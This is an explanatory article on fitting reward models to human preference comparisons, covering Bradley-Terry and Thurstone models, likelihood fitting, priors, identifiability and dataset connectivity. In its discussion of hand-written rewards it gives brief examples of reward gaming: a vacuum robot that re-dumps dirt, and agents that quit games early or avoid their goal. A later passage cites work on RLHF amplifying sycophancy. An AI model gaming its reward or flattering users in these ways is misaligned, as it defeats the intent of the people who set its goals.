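# Learning reward functions from human preference comparisons, the basis of RLHF reward models

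## Background: comparisons, rewards and value weights

Reward learning from human preference comparisons is a family of machine-learning methods for giving an agent a goal that nobody has managed to write down. People compare two behaviours, or two answers from a language model, and pick the one they think is better. A statistical model turns their choices into a reward function, which gives each behaviour or answer a number, with higher numbers meaning better. The agent then trains to get as much reward as it can. The statistical part of the method comes from psychology and is almost a century old. The method is best known as the middle stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant.

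### Policy, reward, feature, weight

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks an action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, the action is the answer, and the policy is the probability of the model giving each possible answer. In their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that many RLHF methods simplify this by treating each prompt as a separate problem, so an answer doesn't affect later prompts.

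A reward function needs something to work on. In the simplest case this is a short list of features, meaning measurable properties of a behaviour or answer, such as its accuracy. Write φ(x, y) for the list of feature values of answer y to prompt x, and w for a list of numbers of the same length, one per feature. The linear reward is then

r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Each feature is multiplied by its weight, and the products are added up. The weights in w, called value weights, determine how much of one good thing the agent should give up to get more of another.

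In this example, a language model has three candidate answers to the same question, and the two features are detail and accuracy. Answer A is long and specific but wrong, B is somewhat detailed and somewhat accurate, and C is correct but has little detail. The last two columns of the table give the rewards under two invented sets of weights.

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Reward if w = (1, 2) | Reward if w = (2, 1) |
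|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Both columns have the same answers with the same features. Swapping the weights reverses the ranking, so an agent that maximises reward gives answer C in one case and answer A in the other.

B's features lie exactly halfway between those of A and C, so its reward does too, and no choice of weights can make B the sole winner. Someone could reasonably prefer the balanced answer to either extreme, but this reward function cannot represent that preference. Its linear form assumes that one more unit of accuracy is worth the same however much detail the answer already has. An engineer can fix this by adding a third feature, such as detail multiplied by accuracy, which is 1 for B and 0 for A and C. But the engineer has to think of that feature, and much of the later work in the field has aimed to remove that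 requirement.

### Three meanings of "value"

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that researchers use "value" to mean both a moral principle and a numerical estimate of future reward, and do not always specify which. The term "value weights" uses the word in a third sense.

In ordinary speech, and in most writing on AI alignment, a value is something people care about, such as honesty or accuracy. A value weight is only the number that multiplies a feature in the reward, and its size depends partly on the feature's units. If the engineers measured accuracy from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 2, a weight of 0.04 would have the same effect as the weight of 2 in the table, even though people would care about accuracy just as much. So we can't conclude from a small weight that people think a feature is unimportant unless we know its units.

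Value weights are also different from the value function of reinforcement learning, which gives the total reward an agent can expect from a given situation onwards if it follows a given policy. A clarifying question might earn little reward itself but lead to a situation of high value, because good answers tend to follow. In the running example, with weights (1, 2), the value of the prompt is 3 under a policy that gives A half the time and C half the time, because that is the policy's expected reward. If the policy switches to giving C every time, the value rises to 4, while the value weights stay the same.

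### Why ask people to compare

The obvious alternative is to write the reward function by hand. This works well for some tasks, but for others a plausible formula goes wrong. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens. A reward given only for success often comes too rarely for an agent to learn from, so the designer adds rewards for things that usually accompany success. The agent then pursues those things for their own sake. Among other cases, the survey cites agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards.

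A designer who has listed all the right features still has to decide how much weight to give each one. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng give driving as an example of a task where it may be difficult to specify exactly how to trade off the different goals. In the running example, most people would say that accuracy matters more than detail, but hardly anyone could say whether it matters twice as much or three and a half times as much.

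People can compare two items without using a scale. To score items reliably, a rater has to keep the meaning of "7 out of 10" steady over hundreds of them, and two raters have to mean the same thing by it. Some early systems nevertheless learned from scores, in the form of numerical rewards that a person gave while watching the agent.

Or one could ask people to show the agent what to do. Kaufmann and colleagues list four difficulties with learning a reward from demonstrations:

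- demonstrations do not in general pin the reward down;
- somebody has to be able to perform the task well;
- the agent has trouble becoming better than its teacher;
- people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

A person may want to be driven differently from how they drive. For language models, Liu and colleagues also note that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one from scratch. Sometimes there is no ideal answer. Lambert asked two language models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is correct in the way that a president's name is, but a reader can still prefer one.

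The drawback is that one comparison carries very little information. It shows which option a person chose, but not why or how strongly they preferred it. If a person chooses C over A in the running example, and the choice faithfully reflects a linear reward, the weight on accuracy must be larger than the weight on detail, but the choice doesn't show how much larger.

People's preferences can also shift as they label many examples in a row, though the usual model treats each judgement as independent. The way a screen displays the options can affect the choice too. Lambert also reports more radical positions from economics. One is that people have preferences about their own preferences and about each other's, which would make any measurement depend on its setting. Another is that "preference" may be a tool for summarising habits, norms and legal constraints more than a description of what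 people value. It is still possible to fit a reward function to comparisons, but these doubts bear on how literally to take the fitted numbers.

### Origins

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical measure, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens or children's drawings. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the observation that the same person, shown the same two specimens on different occasions, will sometimes prefer one and sometimes the other. Thurstone supposed that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a typical level, and he defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. Observers will then often reverse their preference between two specimens that are close together on the scale and seldom between two that are far apart, so the proportion of times they prefer one to the other gives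 the distance between them.

In the simplest version of the law, where all specimens fluctuate equally and independently, the distance is 1.4142 times the normal deviate of that proportion. An even split gives a distance of zero. If the observer prefers one specimen 84% of the time, the deviate is about 1, and the specimens lie about 1.41 units apart, where one unit is the size of the fluctuation. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later called the unit "frankly subjective" but thought the method made up for this by providing formal checks of internal consistency. For instance, the distances from A to B and from B to C should add up to the distance from A to C, which researchers can check against the data.

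Thurstone was more cautious about pooling the judgements of many people. He had to assume that their impressions, too, follow a normal distribution, and he thought this safe only if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular elements. Anyone who trains one reward model on the choices of many annotators makes a similar assumption.

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model that most later work uses, in which the chance of preferring one option to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s to rate the players in a tournament. In his later review *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley named food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the main areas of application. These applications mostly give each item a separate score, so they cannot score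 an item that no one has compared. A variant by A. Springall, described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley Terry model*, makes the logarithm of an item's strength a weighted sum of measured variables. This is the linear reward w·φ, and it can score any new item whose features can be measured.

In 1959, R. Duncan Luce derived the same model from his choice axiom, which implies that the relative odds of choosing between two options do not depend on what other options are available. For pairs, this gives Bradley and Terry's formula. Luce also included a table showing that the predictions for pairs are virtually identical to those of Thurstone's simplest case, so in practice the logistic curve is mostly a matter of convenience. The substantive assumption, which all these models share, is that every option has a position on a single line.

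Reinforcement learning researchers approached the problem through observed behaviour instead of stated choices. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) tries to recover a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that already acts optimally. Ng and Russell wanted the reward, and not just a copy of the behaviour, because they considered it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). A copied policy may fail when the surroundings change slightly, whereas an agent that has the reward can work out a new policy. The main obstacle was degeneracy, their term for the fact that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for everything is one of them, since it makes every policy optimal. Among the rewards that fit, they chose one that separates the observed policy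 as far as possible from other policies. This heuristic is sensible, but it does not come from the data. Abbeel and Ng applied the approach to learning from an expert, and assumed that the expert's reward was a linear combination of known features. Lambert finds little mention of inverse reinforcement learning in the RLHF literature, although the two problems are closely related.

Preference-based reinforcement learning uses stated preferences instead of demonstrations. Kaufmann and colleagues report that Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues introduced it independently in 2011. Fürnkranz and colleagues gave it a formal framework in 2012. Around the same time, Wilson and colleagues used Bayesian inference to learn a policy from questions about pairs of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did over a stretch of time. By 2017, Sadigh and colleagues were learning the reward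 function itself, using an algorithm that selected the next question.

Some of this work learned a policy directly from preferences, without a reward function. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the practical advantages of learning a reward first. Fitting the reward is an ordinary supervised-learning problem, and researchers can test the learned reward separately from the agent. The agent can also keep training on behaviour that no human has judged, because the learned reward scores it in the human's place.

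*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) brought deep neural networks into the procedure, and in 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT made it a standard part of training language models. The name RLHF came into use only in these later years. The 2017 paper still used the older term, though other authors now often cite it as the founding work of RLHF.

### The procedure in order

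The steps follow much the same order for a robot with four hand-chosen features as for a large language model, though the details vary a good deal.

1. The designers decide what the reward can depend on. This means either a list of features or a neural network that computes its own. With a language model they usually begin by training it on answers that people have written, and the resulting model serves as the reference policy, the fixed point from which later training should not stray too far.
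2. The current policy produces pairs of behaviours or answers, and people choose between them. Each recorded choice is one preference comparison. Since human time is expensive, it matters which pairs they see.
3. An algorithm fits the value weights, or the parameters of the network, so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. A reward function learned in this way is a reward model.
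4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy so that it earns more of the learned reward. In RLHF it usually also subtracts a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy.
5. People judge what the new policy produces. If its reward has gone up and their opinion of it has not, the policy has found errors in the reward model, and the designers can collect comparisons on the new behaviour and go back to step 3.

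## Fitting value weights to comparisons

In a linear reward, the features are given, so learning the reward means finding their weights. An engineer has to infer these from conflicting human choices, and so needs a rule that turns the difference in reward between two options into the probability that a person chooses one over the other.

### From noisy impressions to a choice probability

Thurstone's idea that impressions fluctuate gives such a rule. A person's impression of each answer is its reward plus a random error, r₁ + ε₁ for the first and r₂ + ε₂ for the second, and the person picks the answer that makes the better impression. Economists call this a random utility model. The person picks the first answer whenever ε₂ < ε₁ + Δ, where Δ is the reward difference r₁ − r₂.

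How often that happens depends on the distribution of the errors. The Bradley-Terry model follows if the errors are independent and each has a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities. A Gumbel error falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)). So if the first error happens to equal t, the person picks the first answer with probability exp(−e^(−(t+Δ))). Averaging over all values of t, and writing s for e^(−t), gives

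P(first preferred) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−s) · exp(−s·e^(−Δ)) ds = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = σ(Δ),

where σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The formula is simpler in terms of odds: the odds of choosing the first answer are e^Δ to 1, so the reward difference is the logarithm of the odds.

Normally distributed errors lead to Thurstone's model instead. The difference between two independent normal errors is also normal, with √2 times the standard deviation, which gives the factor of 1.4142 in his law. As Luce found, the two models make nearly the same predictions, and they differ most when one option is strongly preferred. If 95% of people prefer P to Q and 95% prefer Q to R, the logistic curve implies that about one person in 360 prefers R to P, and the normal curve implies about one in 2,000. Few comparison datasets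 are large enough to show this difference.

Both models make the stronger assumption that the errors are equally large for every pair. An answer with a subtle mistake is harder to judge than one with an obvious mistake, but neither model can represent this difference.

### The likelihood and its gradient

For comparison number k, let dₖ be the features of the chosen answer minus the features of the rejected one. With a linear reward, the model gives this choice the probability σ(w·dₖ). Multiplying these probabilities over all comparisons gives the likelihood of the weights, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

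L(w) = Σₖ ln σ(w·dₖ).

The maximum-likelihood weights maximize L. As Liu and colleagues point out, finding them is logistic regression on feature differences, so any standard statistics package can do it. The regression normally has no constant term, but an analyst who subtracts the features of the second option on the screen from those of the first can add one to measure any tendency to pick the first option.

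The gradient of L, the direction in which a small change of weights raises it fastest, is

Σₖ (1 − σ(w·dₖ)) dₖ.

Each comparison pulls the weights in the direction of the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. This difference is scaled by the probability that the current weights assigned to the opposite choice. A comparison therefore hardly moves the weights if they gave the actual choice a 99% probability, but pulls with almost the full difference if they gave it 1%.

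The curvature of L is never positive in any direction, so L has no local maximum lower than its global one, and an algorithm that keeps climbing will reach the maximum if there is one. A comparison contributes most to the curvature when the model assigns both choices equal probability.

### The running example

Take a plain answer and two improved versions of it, one with an extra unit of detail and one with an extra unit of accuracy. A hundred people answer two questions. Asked to choose between the plain answer and the detailed version, 80 take the detailed version. Asked to choose between the detailed version and the accurate version, 40 take the detailed one and 60 the accurate one. With w₁ as the weight on detail and w₂ as the weight on accuracy, the log-likelihood is

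L = 80 ln σ(w₁) + 20 ln σ(−w₁) + 60 ln σ(w₂ − w₁) + 40 ln σ(w₁ − w₂).

The gradient with respect to w₂ is 60 − 100σ(w₂ − w₁). It is zero when σ(w₂ − w₁) = 0.6, so w₂ − w₁ = ln(60/40) = 0.405. The gradient with respect to w₁ then reduces to 80 − 100σ(w₁), which is zero when w₁ = ln(80/20) = ln 4 = 1.386. Adding the two logarithms gives w₂ = ln 6 = 1.792.

The ratio of the weights means that one unit of accuracy is worth about 1.29 units of detail, a figure few people could have stated directly.

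Nobody in this example has compared the accurate version with the plain answer, but the weights predict odds of e^1.792 = 6 to 1 for the accurate version, so six people in seven, or 85.7%, should prefer it. These odds are the product of two others: 4 to 1 for detailed over plain, and 1.5 to 1 for accurate over detailed. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Hamilton, Tawn and Firth credit I. J. Good with showing in 1955 that this multiplication rule is enough to derive the model.

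Hamilton and colleagues also describe an argument by Thomas Jech that makes the rule more intuitive. Suppose we can compare the accurate version with the plain one only through the detailed version. The accurate version wins if it beats the detailed version and the detailed version beats the plain one, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The plain version wins if both results go the other way, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Mixed results don't count. The ratio of 0.48 to 0.08 is again 6 to 1. Jech called this the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, a claim they find "a little bold".

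### What a missed prediction would show

We first need to rule out chance. If all the answers are independent, the fitted accuracy weight has a standard error of 0.32, and a new group of 100 people adds sampling error. Given both sources of error, the model would be compatible with about 72 to 93 of those 100 people choosing the accurate version.

Suppose the groups are very large and only 70% prefer the accurate version to the plain one. Adding a feature would not help, because three answers have only two independent reward differences, and the two weights can already set both to any value. The problem must be in how the model turns rewards into choices.

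*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states that a reward function can reproduce a set of choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Here the loop runs from plain to detailed to accurate and back to plain. With 85.7% on the last pair, the sum is 1.386 + 0.405 − 1.792, which is zero apart from rounding. With 70%, it is 1.386 + 0.405 − 0.847 = 0.944.

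Replacing the logistic curve would not fix the model either. Thurstone's normal curve predicts 86.3%, almost the same as before. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes strong stochastic transitivity, which holds for every model in which the probability of choice rises with the difference between two scores. If a majority prefers the accurate version to the detailed one and a majority prefers the detailed version to the plain one, then the majority for accurate over plain must be at least as large as the larger of the two, which is 80% in the example. A result of 82% might be a reason to try another curve, but 70% would rule out every model of this kind.

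A different problem would arise if the three proportions fitted but the model failed on a fourth answer, one with an extra unit of both detail and accuracy. The linear reward gives this answer an advantage of 1.386 + 1.792 = 3.178 over the plain one, so the model predicts that 96% of people will prefer it. If the true figure were 90%, a reward function could still represent all the choices, but detail and accuracy together would be worth less than the sum of their separate values. The engineer would need to add a feature for the combination.

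The 70% could arise because people in the group have different values, or because they judge some pairs more carefully than others. Xing models the second possibility by multiplying each pair's reward difference by an attention factor. If people gave the accurate-versus-plain pair slightly less than half the attention they gave the other two, its true reward difference of 1.792 would shrink to 0.847, which produces 70%. A near-even split can therefore mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way few people noticed, and choices alone do not distinguish these cases.

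Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Xing gives an example with three items in which the majority is right about every pair, but the fitted reward puts the second-best item first. The same thing happens in the running example if equal numbers of people judge each pair, and 80% prefer detailed to plain, 55% prefer accurate to detailed, and 60% prefer accurate to plain. Most people prefer the accurate version in both of its pairs. But when every pair has the same number of judgements, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by their total wins. Per 100 judgements of each pair, the detailed version has 80 + 45 = 125 wins and the accurate version 55 + 60 = 115, so the detailed version gets the higher reward.

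Xing tested for loops in the votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models, and found more than sampling noise would explain. This counts against giving each model a single score. It is weaker evidence for the attention theory, because pooling votes across many prompts and voters can also create loops.

If people consistently favour a familiar format regardless of content, the log-odds still add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. The fitted reward can then predict their choices correctly, but it includes their liking for the format, and we can't tell from the comparisons that this is a mistake.

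With thousands of answers, nobody checks loops one by one. Researchers usually set aside some comparisons and see how well the fitted reward predicts them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility. In a calibrated model, people choose the favoured answer about six times in seven across all pairs where the model predicts 85.7%. Accuracy alone would miss some errors. Doubling both weights in the example leaves every ranking unchanged, but it raises the predicted share for accurate over plain from 85.7% to 97.3%.

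### Priors, and data without a finite answer

If all 100 people had preferred the detailed version to the plain one, there would be no maximum-likelihood weight on detail. Raising the weight would always make the unanimous choice more likely, so the fitting algorithm would keep increasing the weight without converging.

In 1957, L. R. Ford found the exact condition under which the maximum-likelihood scores are finite and unique, up to a constant added to all of them, when every item has its own score. However the items are divided into a first and a second group, someone must have preferred an item in the first to an item in the second. The condition fails if an item has never lost a comparison, or if a group of items has never been compared with the rest. When scores are computed from weighted features, the condition is that no set of weights other than zero agrees with every recorded choice,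 where a tie in scores counts as agreement. If some set of weights agrees with every choice and gives the preferred item a higher score in at least one, multiplying those weights by ever larger numbers keeps improving the fit. If a nonzero set of weights produces only ties, the data do not determine the weights in that direction. Either problem is more likely with many features and few comparisons.

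The common remedy is regularisation, which subtracts a penalty for large weights from the log-likelihood. Ridge regularisation subtracts (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂² + …), and Fang and colleagues note that this guarantees a unique, finite set of weights whatever people chose. With λ = 1, a unanimous vote of 100 people on the detail question alone gives a weight of 3.36, which means a 97% preference.

The penalty looks arbitrary, but it has a Bayesian interpretation. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that describes what the analyst considers plausible before seeing any choices. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior distribution:

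p(w | choices) ∝ p(w) · Πₖ σ(w·dₖ).

If each weight has an independent normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ, the most probable weights under the posterior are the ridge weights. Fang and colleagues list other priors in use, such as Dirichlet distributions on the items' strengths. For most of these priors, including the normal, the posterior has no simple formula. A computer can evaluate the posterior on a grid when there are two weights, and draws random samples from it when there are many.

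The main benefit is a range of weights instead of a single best guess. In the running example, with a very wide prior and a normal approximation to the posterior, the weight on accuracy lies between 1.16 and 2.42 with 95% probability. The weights on accuracy and detail are strongly correlated, at 0.77. The data measure accuracy only by comparison with detail, so if the estimate for detail is too high, the estimate for accuracy probably is too. This shared error has less effect on the difference between the weights, and the posterior probability that accuracy has the larger weight is about 98%. An analyst can also use the posterior to decide which question to ask next.

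A prior changes the answer most when data are scarce. The following weights all come from the same 80–20 and 60–40 splits:

| People per question | Standard deviation of the prior | Weight on detail | Weight on accuracy | Predicted share for accurate over plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no prior | 1.39 | 1.79 | 85.7% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.22 | 1.56 | 82.7% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 68.0% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 52.8% |

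The order of the weights changes in the last row. The fitted reward puts detail first, although 60 out of 100 people chose accuracy over detail. To explain both results, the accuracy weight has to be the larger of two fairly large numbers, and a narrow prior penalises large numbers heavily. The best fit under that penalty explains part of the strong vote for detail and fails to explain the weaker vote for accuracy. Regularisation can therefore reverse a trade-off shown in the data, as well as make the fit more cautious. The width of the prior also has to suit the units of the features. If accuracy is measured from 0 to 100, its weight is so small that the same penalty barely affects it.

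### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

In most theory about Bradley-Terry fitting, researchers assume true rewards exist and ask how quickly an algorithm finds them. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) instead ask when any reward function can reproduce a dataset's preferences. They treat the dataset as a random source of triplets, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

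The condition compares the probability of drawing the triplet "y chosen, y′ rejected" with that of drawing the same pair with the choice reversed. A Bradley-Terry model fits exactly if and only if the ratio of the first probability to the second always equals h(x, y) / h(x, y′) for some positive function h. The reward is then the logarithm of h. In the running example, h could be 1 for the plain answer, 4 for the detailed version and 6 for the accurate one. This is the odds rule again, with the advantage that it applies to the whole dataset.

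The ratio is difficult to check directly, but we can relate it to how people collect the data. If the chosen and rejected answers to each prompt are drawn independently from two separate distributions, the preferences in the dataset always fit a Bradley-Terry model. The reward of an answer is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among chosen answers to its probability among rejected answers. For example, suppose a rejected answer is equally likely to be plain, detailed or accurate, while a chosen answer is plain, detailed or accurate with probabilities 1/11, 4/11 and 6/11. An accurate answer is then chosen over a plain one six times as often as the reverse.

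A dataset meets this independence condition by design if one program writes good answers and another independently writes bad ones. It fails the condition if someone produces the good answer by editing the bad one, a common way to make training pairs. Pukdee and colleagues treat a strong violation as a warning sign. It is only a warning sign because independence is sufficient but not necessary for preferences to fit a Bradley-Terry model. Their converse result shows only that whenever preferences fit the model, some independent source would have produced the same preferences. The actual source may not have been independent.

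The software returns a reward function even when none fits the preferences exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the training loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over all pairs, of the KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and the fitted ones. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data. Minimizing the loss therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences by this weighted average.

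Because of that weighting, the fitted reward partly depends on which questions people happened to answer. Here is the running example again, with the third proportion at 70%:

| Pair | True share | Fit with equal numbers per pair | Fit with ten times as many accurate-versus-plain judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed over plain | 80% | 73.6% | 70.5% |
| Accurate over detailed | 60% | 53.6% | 50.5% |
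| Accurate over plain | 70% | 76.4% | 70.9% |

With equal numbers of judgements for each pair, the fit is wrong by 6.4 percentage points on every pair. With ten times as many judgements of the last pair, it gets that pair nearly right, but the predicted majority for accurate over detailed almost disappears. People's preferences are the same in both columns. When a Bradley-Terry model does fit the preferences, the mix of questions affects only how precise the weights are.

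To test the result, Pukdee and colleagues built artificial preferences that no reward function can represent, but for which they knew the closest Bradley-Terry model. They trained one network on these preferences and another on ordinary Bradley-Terry preferences with the same target reward. After 131,072 triplets, both networks had come close to that reward. Their predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the ordinary preferences and 6.6 for the others. More data shrinks the error on the ordinary preferences towards zero, but part of the 6.6-point error will remain.

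The best-fitting model can also rank groups of answers wrongly. An appendix to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four answers in two groups, where the preferences do not fit the logistic curve. The log-odds from the true preferences favour the first group, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward gives that group the lower average. The example is artificial and shows only that this can happen.

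### Margin and connectivity

Even if the model is right, a finite dataset gives only approximate rewards. Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that determine how many comparisons are enough. The first is the margin, the true difference in reward between two answers. A fitted reward ranks two answers correctly as long as its error in the difference is smaller than the margin, so larger margins allow larger errors.

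The second is connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover the distinctions that will matter later. If two candidate reward functions disagree about the test answers, we can use the training data to tell them apart if they also disagree about the training pairs. Connectivity is the smallest ratio, over all pairs of candidates, of their mean squared disagreement on training pairs to the variance of their disagreement over test answers. For a linear reward, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from feature differences. In the running example, if the two features are uncorrelated in the test answers and each has a variance of 1, asking the two questions equally often gives a connectivity of 0.19. Asking only about detail gives zero, because two reward functions that differ only in their accuracy weight then make identical predictions on every training pair.

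The two quantities combine in a lower bound on the share of test pairs that the fitted reward orders correctly. With high probability, and for any threshold m,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with margin at least m) − constant × C / (m² × connectivity).

C is larger for more flexible reward functions and shrinks as the number of comparisons n increases, roughly as 1/√n for a linear reward. Halving the connectivity doubles the last term, and offsetting that takes about four times as many comparisons. This guarantee covers bad cases, so actual accuracy can be much higher.

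In simulations with 16 items, accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Scaling up all the rewards increased the margins but reduced connectivity. With strong preferences, the chosen answer is nearly always one of the few best, so the data contain few comparisons among the others. In that situation, choosing rejected answers to improve connectivity raised accuracy, but it did not help when the margins were too small.

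The researchers then trained linear reward functions on 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets, using features from a fixed language model. They tested all of these functions on pairs from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
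| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF despite its smaller margins, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its higher connectivity. The other two datasets also focus on safety, while the test pairs cover general instructions. UltraFeedback, which had the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity, did best.

Four datasets are few for a claim about two factors, and the first two do not fit the pattern. PKU-SafeRLHF has the smaller margin and lower connectivity of the two, but its accuracy is slightly higher, although the difference is within the noise. The "correct" test labels came from another reward model, not from people. The connectivity values are probably also rough. Connectivity is 1 by definition when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, but the estimate for UltraFeedback against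 its own test set is below 0.001. Smallest eigenvalues are hard to estimate from 10,000 pairs when there are thousands of features.

An engineer can compute connectivity before collecting any choices, because it depends only on the pairs and their features. But the true margins depend on the reward the engineer is trying to learn, and Pukdee and colleagues leave open how to measure or increase them in practice.

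## Which comparisons to collect, and what they cannot settle

An engineer can reduce sampling error by asking more people, but even unlimited comparisons of the same kind would not determine some properties of a reward function. These properties are not identifiable from that kind of data, so the engineer needs different comparisons or an extra assumption to determine them.

### The added constant and the scale

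Under the Bradley-Terry model, people's choices depend only on the difference between two answers' rewards. Adding 10 to every reward leaves these differences unchanged, so comparisons cannot show whether the 10 was added. People normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the added constant can even differ between prompts. An answer that scores 7 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 3 on another.

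Comparisons also leave the scale of the weights undetermined. Suppose people choose the first answer with probability σ(κΔ), where Δ is the reward difference and κ measures how consistently they pick the better answer. Weights of (1.386, 1.792) with κ = 1 give every choice the same probability as weights of (0.693, 0.896) with κ = 2, so the data determine only the product of κ and the weights. The usual fit sets κ to 1, so its weights express value in units of the noise in people's choices. If the same people answered more carelessly, both weights would shrink, but one unit of accuracy would still be worth 1.29 units of detail. The scale later affects how strongly an agent favours its best option.

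Some noise is useful, though. If everyone always preferred the accurate version to the detailed one and the detailed version to the plain one, weights of (1, 1.1) and (1, 100) would predict the same choices. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for agents that act over many steps. If the noise follows the logistic curve and researchers know its level, unlimited comparisons between all possible stretches of behaviour determine the reward of every step that can occur. Without noise, the comparisons determine only the order of those stretches. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result for noisy comparisons relies heavily on the exact form of the noise, and real annotators' mistakes may not have that form.

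A ranking of outcomes is enough for choosing between guaranteed outcomes, but not between gambles. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe an agent that can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A person who compares single outcomes without error gives the same answers in both cases, because the prize still ranks above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss.

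An added constant can do harm when an agent acts for a variable number of steps. In another example from Knox and colleagues, an agent loses 1 for every step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward is 2 too high at every step, the agent earns 1 per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Comparisons between stretches of equal length cannot reveal this error, because it adds the same amount to both. The stronger result of Skalse and colleagues avoids the problem by allowing comparisons between stretches of different lengths. Developers can also give every episode the same length, and Knox and colleagues suspect that this common practice is partly a response to the problem. The constant makes no difference for a language model that gives one answer per prompt, because every answer receives it once. But if a developer adds up rewards over a conversation, a positive constant per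 reply favours longer conversations.

Other ambiguities are harmless, such as the one created by potential shaping. In potential shaping, a designer assigns a number to every state and adds to each step's reward the new state's number minus the old one's. A robot might gain 5 for entering the kitchen and lose 5 for leaving it. Over a complete run from a fixed starting point, the added amounts sum to a constant, so comparisons of complete runs cannot reveal the shaping. The shaping also doesn't change which policy is best. However, a researcher cannot read the reward for entering the kitchen as a measure of how much people value kitchens.

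All of this concerns the environment in which people made the comparisons. If the agent later reaches states that were impossible there, the learned reward for those states depends mostly on how the learning algorithm happens to extrapolate.

### Features that move together

Poor coverage can leave the ratio of the weights, the quantity that matters most, undetermined. Suppose that in every pair, one answer has one more unit of detail and one more unit of accuracy than the other, and 96% of people choose it. The odds are 24 to 1, so the two weights add up to ln 24, or about 3.178, but the choices give no information about how to divide that sum between detail and accuracy.

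| Weights (detail, accuracy) | Predicted share | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ln 24, 0) | 96% | 6.36 | 3.18 | 0 |
| (0, ln 24) | 96% | 0 | 3.18 | 6.36 |
| (ln 4, ln 6) | 96% | 2.77 | 3.18 | 3.58 |

B has exactly one unit of each feature, so its reward is the sum of the weights, which is the same in every row. The first two rows rank A and C in opposite orders. Asking a million more people the same question would measure the sum very precisely but would not determine how A and C rank. Ridge regularisation would return two equal weights and a three-way tie, but the tie would come from the penalty, not from people's choices.

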